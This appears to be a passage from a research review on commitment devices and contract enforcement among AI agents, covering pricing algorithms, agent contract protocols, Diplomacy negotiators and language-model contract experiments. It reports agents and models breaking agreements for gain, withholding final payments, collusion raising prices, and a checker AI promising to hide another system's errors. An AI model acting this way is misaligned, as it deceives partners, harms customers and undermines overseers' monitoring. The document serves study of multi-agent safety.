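Brown and MacKay used a model fitted to the retailers' prices and market shares to estimate what would happen if all the retailers set prices simultaneously. Compared with that scenario, they estimate that the pricing technology raised average prices by 5% and profits by 10%. These estimates depend on the model because the data include no period before the retailers had the technology.

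A change in one firm's pricing speed provides a better test. Byrne and colleagues studied a petrol retailer that could no longer react quickly to rivals' prices because of a legal settlement, and found that differences in pricing speed raise prices (cited in Brown and MacKay, 2025, *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*).

The 2025 paper also explains how a fast seller can gain more by committing to its rule for longer. The seller sets a high target price for its rival and commits to undercutting the rival quickly if it charges less. The threat is effective because the seller is fast, and the commitment stops the seller from abandoning its own high price for a short-term gain. In the model, consumers can end up worse off than if the two firms colluded. The rival does not need to know about the rule. If it learns only from its own prices and profits, it finds that price cuts bring in few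 customers and gradually raises its price, much as Column learned to play Right against a fixed policy.

### When a software agent signs

A software agent is not a legal person, so its agreements generally bind the person or business that uses it. In the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act allows electronic agents to form contracts even if nobody reviewed their actions or the terms. A 2024 model law from UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for trade law, supports automated contracts across borders. The parties may still disagree about whether an agent had authority to accept a deal. A draft of the Legal Context Protocol warns that a digital signature alone does not settle that question.

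The American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* describes an open standard, launched on 24 June 2026, for recording the terms of agents' transactions. Before paying, an agent retrieves the terms and checks that their hash matches the one it was quoted. The payment record includes the hash, and each side keeps a copy of the terms. In a dispute, either side can recompute the hash from its copy to prove which terms applied. The parties can also choose the governing law and how to resolve disputes.

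The association states that the protocol "does not make an agreement enforceable". It proves what the parties agreed but does not block payments or check whether the seller delivered. A court or arbitrator still has to decide whether someone broke the agreement, and the losing side needs assets to pay with. For small transactions, a dispute can cost more than the deal was worth. The draft Legal Context Protocol standard therefore has an optional *Level 4*, which includes links to escrow and to services that check delivery before or around the time of payment.

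If a business loses such a dispute, the business pays, not its agent. The prospect of paying affects the agent's choices only if the business has built that cost into the agent's instructions or training.

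## When the device assumed in training is missing or unreliable

An agent trained with a commitment device that never fails can learn to rely on enforcement that it will not have later.

### How reliable enforcement has to be

In Christoffersen and colleagues' contract for the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who defects pays the other 1.5. Suppose both players have signed, but the transfer goes through only with probability *q*.

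If Column cooperates, Row gets -1 by cooperating and an average of 0 - 1.5*q* by defecting, so cooperating is better only if *q* exceeds 2/3. If Column defects, Row averages -3 + 1.5*q* by cooperating, because Column's payment sometimes arrives, and -2 by defecting, because the two payments cancel out on average. Cooperating is again better only if *q* exceeds 2/3. The table shows Row's average payoff.

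| *q* | Row cooperates, Column cooperates | Row defects, Column cooperates | Row cooperates, Column defects | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | -1 | -1.5 | -1.5 | -2 |
| 0.8 | -1 | -1.2 | -1.8 | -2 |
| 0.5 | -1 | -0.75 | -2.25 | -2 |
| 0 | -1 | 0 | -3 | -2 |

For a payment *t* to sustain cooperation, *q* × *t* must exceed the gain of 1 from defecting, so a small change in reliability can reverse the outcome. With the 1.5 payment, lowering *q* from 0.7 to 0.6 changes the only equilibrium from mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

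A larger payment can deter defection even if the enforcer fails more often, but large penalties can discourage learners from signing, and they do more harm if the enforcer sometimes charges cooperators by mistake. If a cooperator has to pay with probability *e*, defecting raises the chance of paying only from *e* to *q*, so the condition becomes (*q* - *e*) × *t* > 1. With *q* at 0.9 and *e* at 0.3, a payment of 1.5 is too small.

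In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) simulated a town in which ten agents, all running a Grok model, could steal from, intimidate or punch one another. An intimidation gained the offender 80 points of influence and a proven report took away 210, so intimidation would stop being worthwhile once more than 38% of offenders were punished. Agents reported only about a third of crimes. The average penalty for an intimidation was therefore about 69 points when a signed record supplied the proof and about 34 when proof depended on witnesses, both less than the 80 points gained.

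The threshold also assumes that agents respond to their expected payoffs. One agent in the town, which was instructed to seek conflict, committed 86% of the crimes and received 54 of the 57 sanctions. The median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time, so a larger penalty might not have deterred this agent either. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports a similar failure. Letting players punish each other raised people's final contributions to a shared pot by about 12 tokens but slightly lowered those of language-model agents.

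### What a policy does when its device is gone

Suppose a designer trains a policy at *q* = 1 and deploys it, without further training, where *q* = 0. The policy's input includes the signed contract but nothing about enforcement. Row sees the same contract as in training, cooperates, and gets -3 against a defector. If Row can tell that the device is gone, it may defect, which gets it -2 against a defector and 0 against a partner that still cooperates under the contract.

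Two copies of the trusting policy would still cooperate and get -1 each, so a test that pairs the agent only with copies of itself would miss the problem. Two copies that detected the failure would get -2 each. Detection protects each agent from exploitation but brings back the original dilemma.

The effect of losing a device probably depends on how it worked. Under reward transfers or penalties, agents choose their own actions, and cooperation may persist as a habit until further training removes it. In the penalty version of Hughes and colleagues' contracts, for example, agents could break a promise at any time but mostly kept it because they had learned to avoid the penalty. If the environment instead blocks every action except the promised one, an agent never has to choose that action during training, so there is little reason to expect that it would do so without the device. Zhu and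 colleagues' agents had learned to defect outside joint commitments, so they would probably defect as soon as the device was removed.

The claims here are predictions, because no published MARL experiment appears to have trained agents with a commitment device, removed or weakened it, and measured what they did next. Researchers often treat the device as given. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023), for instance, works out which transfers agents should commit to but leaves open how to enforce them. The closest evidence comes from agents programmed to trust agreements and from language models under contracts that nobody enforces.

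### Other mismatches

Training and deployment can differ in several other ways. For games from earlier sections, the table compares the agent's average payoff under the conditions it trained for with its payoff in deployment.

| What is different in deployment | Game and behaviour | As in training | In deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enforces the contract | Prisoner's Dilemma; the agent cooperates, its partner defects | -1.5 | -3 |
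| Enforcement works half the time | The same | -1.5 | -2.25 |
| The partner cannot see the commitment | Up-and-Down game; the agent commits to Down | 3 | 1 |
| The partner never consents | Prisoner's Dilemma with joint plans | -1 | -2 |
| A corrupt enforcer charges the victim | Prisoner's Dilemma; the agent cooperates, its partner defects | -1.5 | -4.5 |
| The opponent can make threats | Chicken; the agent trained without devices | -0.10 | -1.9 |

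A commitment that others cannot see may be worse than none. In the Up-and-Down game, a follower who doesn't know that Row has committed to Down will expect Up and play Left. Row then gets 1 instead of the 2 it would have got without the commitment.

Many agents on an open network will not use the same device, so some partners are likely never to consent. With Zhu and colleagues' device, one such partner would make all the agents go back to defecting. Christoffersen and colleagues' agents can at least practise for this case, because the contracts used in training include the null contract. But they never train with a contract that agents sign and nobody enforces.

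Hyland-Wood and colleagues also tested a corrupt enforcer. They divided their agents among three organisations, one of which hosted the platform and judged complaints. When the host was honest, the platform refused every attempted crime. The researchers then programmed the host to let its own agents' crimes through, delete them from the log and file false reports against other agents. Over five runs, the host allowed 71 crimes, rejected all 42 complaints and upheld all 55 of its own false reports.

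When every organisation checked each action for itself, the same cheating had no effect. The simulation's rules guaranteed this result as long as the other two organisations were honest. When the host was corrupt, agents from the honest organisations filed 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, although the host upheld none. No agent proposed expelling the host's agents. An agent that depends on an enforcer may therefore fail to recognise, or at least to act on, clear signs that the enforcer is cheating.

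The reverse problem arises when agents trained without devices meet opponents that can commit to threats. In Chicken, players who cannot commit each go straight 10% of the time and average a payoff of -0.10. If an opponent commits to going straight and the agent cannot perceive this, the agent still goes straight 10% of the time and averages 0.9 × (-1) + 0.1 × (-10) = -1.9. An agent that saw the commitment would swerve and lose only 1.

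But if an agent is known to give way to such commitments, opponents have a reason to make them. They would gain nothing by committing against an agent that ignored commitments. Weis and colleagues' extortion results showed that adaptive agents in longer games have a similar weakness.

### Broken agreements in Diplomacy

In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when only some players treat agreements as binding. Diplomacy is a seven-player war game on a map of Europe. Each round, the players negotiate and then all move at once. Alliances are valuable because one player's units can support another's attack, but the rules do not enforce promises.

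The researchers started with neural networks that had learned to play without communication, first by imitating people and then by reinforcement learning. They froze these networks and added two ways to negotiate. In one, two players could agree not to attack each other's territory, or help others attack it, on the next turn. In the other, they could agree on the exact moves of all their units. Agents simulated the next turn under possible deals and looked for ones that benefited both sides.

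The first group, called Baseline Negotiators, kept every agreement and assumed that others would too. When they agreed on exact moves, they won up to 2.49 times as often as agents that could not communicate, and when they agreed on peace, they won up to 56% more often.

Kramár and colleagues also added agents that broke agreements. A Simple Deviator signed agreements and chose its moves as if it had not. A Conditional Deviator searched for the move that would work best if its partner kept the agreement. Simple Deviators beat the Baseline Negotiators, and Conditional Deviators won two to three times as often as the Baseline Negotiators did. Trusting agreements gave the Baseline Negotiators an advantage over silent opponents, but it also let deviators predict their moves.

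Two kinds of defensive agent behaved like Baseline Negotiators until another player deviated from an agreement with them. Binary Negotiators then refused all further deals with the deviator, which greatly reduced the deviators' advantage and sometimes reversed it. Sanctioning Agents then chose moves to maximise their own chance of winning minus the deviator's. When they outnumbered the deviators, each deviator won much less often than each Sanctioning Agent.

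Conditional Deviators provoked these responses early because they broke agreements for even a slight gain. Kramár and colleagues therefore tuned a Learned Deviator to play against six Sanctioning Agents. It kept every agreement until breaking one offered a large enough gain and the other players were too weak to retaliate.

| | Peace agreements | Agreements on exact moves |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements the Learned Deviator kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
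| Average turn of its first breach | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a breach | 101 turns | 110 turns |
| How much more often it won than a Sanctioning Agent | 1.7% | 1.0% |

Sanctions made the deviator keep its agreements nearly all the time and left it only a slight advantage. It won about 53% of the games in which it broke an agreement, but the breach may not have caused those wins, because the deviator had waited for a favourable position to do so.

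Imposing sanctions also lowers the payoff of the agents that impose them. Kramár and colleagues found that their sanctioning population was only close to an equilibrium, so agents that kept learning might stop punishing or start breaking agreements themselves. In Ng and Shen's simulated market, an arrangement that relied on such sanctions ranked last of the eight arrangements, partly because agents left the sanctioning to others.

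The Diplomacy experiments show how much an agent can lose by trusting agreements that nothing enforces. But the researchers wrote this trust into the Baseline Negotiators, and the frozen networks could not learn from being betrayed. The experiments therefore do not show that agents trained with a commitment device would learn to trust agreements and keep trusting them without the device.

### Language models under unenforced contracts

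An agent can also stop complying. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja and Zimmermann (2026) had language models carry out supply contracts with no enforcement. In the main setting, a customer and a caterer alternate payments and deliveries over 11 weeks, while ingredient prices change and food may spoil.

The researchers paired Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol with a program that complied until the other side broke the contract. The models, instructed to maximise their own payoff, broke it first in 16% to 90% of games. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate when it played the customer, typically withholding the final payment after receiving all the goods. Making the contracts easier to keep did not reduce the rates. Telling the models not to break the contract first, or telling them they would deal with the same party again, cut the rates to between 2.8%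 and 13.1%, but often substantially lowered their payoffs.

Withholding the last payment resembles the Learned Deviator's late betrayal. In both cases the agent complied while its partner could still respond, so its record was poor evidence of what it would do at the end.

Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, compared groups of five language models with and without a manager that could fine or reward them. The models decided how much to contribute to a shared pot over 20 rounds. The paper reports that a manager raised Grok 3's cooperation rate from 16% to 100%. But in this comparison, only the groups with a manager could talk. In another of the paper's experiments, talk alone raised Grok 3's rate to 95%, so the manager may have added little.

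Mixed groups that could always talk give a fairer comparison. With an elected manager, the models contributed something in 99% to 100% of cases. Without one, the rate was 9 to 19.5 percentage points lower in every mix that included Qwen Plus, and 0.5 points lower in the mix that did not. Each group started afresh, so the experiment does not show how agents would behave after losing a manager they were used to.

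### Preparing agents for failure

Varying enforcement during training is one remedy, but it can backfire if agents cannot observe how strong enforcement is in each game. Suppose the payment is 1.5 and the environment draws *q* at random between 0 and 1 for each game. A defector then pays 0.75 on average, which is less than the gain of 1 from defecting, so agents learn to defect even in games where the device works. If *q* varies between 0.5 and 1, the average payment is 1.125, so agents learn to cooperate every time, even when *q* is 0.5 and a partner could exploit them.

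Agents that observe *q* can learn to cooperate above 2/3 and defect below it. If *q* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, two such agents average about -1.67 instead of -2. Christoffersen and colleagues' method would need little change to train such agents, because a designer could add the enforcement probability to the contract terms the agents already receive.

The agents also need a trustworthy source for *q*. A partner's assurance that the contract is enforceable is no more reliable than the partner's signature on it, and secure hardware cannot show whether the enforcement program receives true information. Agents could estimate *q* from past breaches, but a device that deters most breaches leaves few to learn from. If the device penalised 13 of 20 breaches, the true rate could easily be 50% or 80%, and under the 1.5 contract the agents should behave in opposite ways at those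 two rates.

A safe fallback limits the loss when an agent misjudges the device. For example, the program that Sajja and Zimmermann paired with the language models keeps the contract until the other side breaks it, then protects itself. In a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that cooperated until its partner first defected would score -21 against a constant defector, only 1 less than if it had always defected.

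This fallback is less useful among strangers, because the agent loses that 1 again with every new defector. It also cannot prevent a single large breach at the end, so agents still need deposits or small instalments when much is at stake. Some models are also slow to protect themselves. As a supplier, Claude Opus 5 lost an average of 19.6 to a customer that never paid, while GPT-5.6 Sol lost nothing.

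Human intervention is another possible fallback, but it helps only if people have enough time and information to know when to override the system. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) gives a cautionary example from the 2003 Iraq war, when an automated American missile-defence system shot down a British aircraft and killed both people on board. The operators had one minute to override the system but trusted it.

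Designers should also test agents with unfamiliar partners. Hammond and colleagues warn that a negotiating agent trained with too narrow a range of partners can become catastrophically overconfident when the stakes are high. Sun and colleagues add that agents trained together often develop arbitrary conventions, which can fail with people or independently trained agents. In experiments by Weis and colleagues, agents trained without varied partners ended in mutual defection. This supports training with varied partners, although the experiments involved no commitment device.

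Researchers could run a test in which they freeze agents trained with a perfect device and then lower *q* in steps from 1 to 0. The agents' partners should include copies of themselves, agents that always defect, agents that never sign, and agents that break a promise only when nobody can retaliate. Repeating the test while the agents continue to learn would show how quickly they adapt and how much they lose in the meantime.

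### The case for better devices

These remedies mainly limit losses. None of them makes cooperating better for an agent than defecting in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma without enforcement, which is a strong reason to improve the devices. Sun and colleagues call for more research on devices that do not rely on a trusted central party, and for tests of cooperative agents on real blockchains, where attackers have money at stake. They consider regulation too slow for this purpose, and identity checks impractical because software agents can easily create false identities.

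The results from the simulated town also favour devices that make a breach impossible over those that punish it afterwards. When Hyland-Wood and colleagues programmed the platform to block crimes before they took effect, it stopped every attempt, including those by the agent that sanctions had failed to deter. The researchers designed the underlying system themselves, but the result requires little trust in their judgement because an agent cannot carry out an action that the platform rejects. However, someone has to list the forbidden actions. In one run that limited intimidation, the agents reached the limit and switched to punching.

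Listing actions is not enough when the promise concerns how a complicated agent will behave in new situations. Leskelä suggests that AI systems could jointly build a much more capable arbitrator to check one another's intentions. No single system could easily bias the arbitrator, since all of them would watch its construction. But building it might take more resources than the agreements are worth, and nobody knows how capable it would need to be. Leskelä points out that humans mostly do not understand even the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons.

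Agents with better devices still need to be prepared for failure, and may even be less ready for it. When a policy is trained at *q* = 0.99, the penalty fails in only 1% of breaches, and relying on the contract remains the best choice throughout training. The policy would therefore learn almost nothing about how to act if the device stopped working.

### Collusion and extortion

Reliable devices also enforce harmful agreements. If cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma means keeping prices high, the 1.5 contract enforces a cartel's agreement at its customers' expense. Courts generally refuse to enforce price-fixing agreements, so cartel members cannot sue one another for cheating, but a smart contract holding their deposits would still penalize a member who cheated.

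Hammond and colleagues use collusion to mean secretive cooperation at others' expense, and note that AI systems may learn it without their developers intending it. They cite evidence that, in German markets with two competitors, petrol stations that adopted pricing algorithms increased their margins by 28%. These algorithms needed no formal commitment device, but such a device could make a similar arrangement harder to undercut. Collusion could also weaken safety measures that rely on AI systems not cooperating, such as having one system check another's work. If the two could make binding agreements, the checker could credibly promise to stay silent about errors in return for a favour.

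Commitment can make extortion more profitable even when the extortionist keeps a promise. Hammond and colleagues give the example of ransomware, which locks a victim's data until the victim pays. Suppose the data is worth 100 to the victim, who thinks the criminals have a 40% chance of restoring it after payment. The victim should pay no more than 40. If a smart contract releases the key automatically on payment, the victim may pay up to 100. The device protects a victim who pays, but gives criminals more reason to attack.

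With threats, the danger is that the device carries them out when it should not. Removing human control makes a threat more credible but lets a false alarm trigger it, as with automatic nuclear retaliation. One automated commitment could also set off others across a network. Hammond and colleagues therefore recommend limiting which commitments AI agents can make and in what settings, and keeping people involved where the stakes are high. They also favour reputation systems, which they consider harder to misuse. An agent can gain a reputation for carrying out threats only by bearing the losses from doing so and then escaping punishment.

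Requiring consent offers partial protection. An extortionist could not use Zhu and colleagues' device to bind itself to a threat, because the target would reject the plan. But a consent requirement does not prevent collusion, because a cartel does not need its customers' consent. Banning every commitment to cause harm would not be safe either, because it would also stop agents from binding themselves to resist extortion and from agreeing to the penalties that make ordinary contracts credible.
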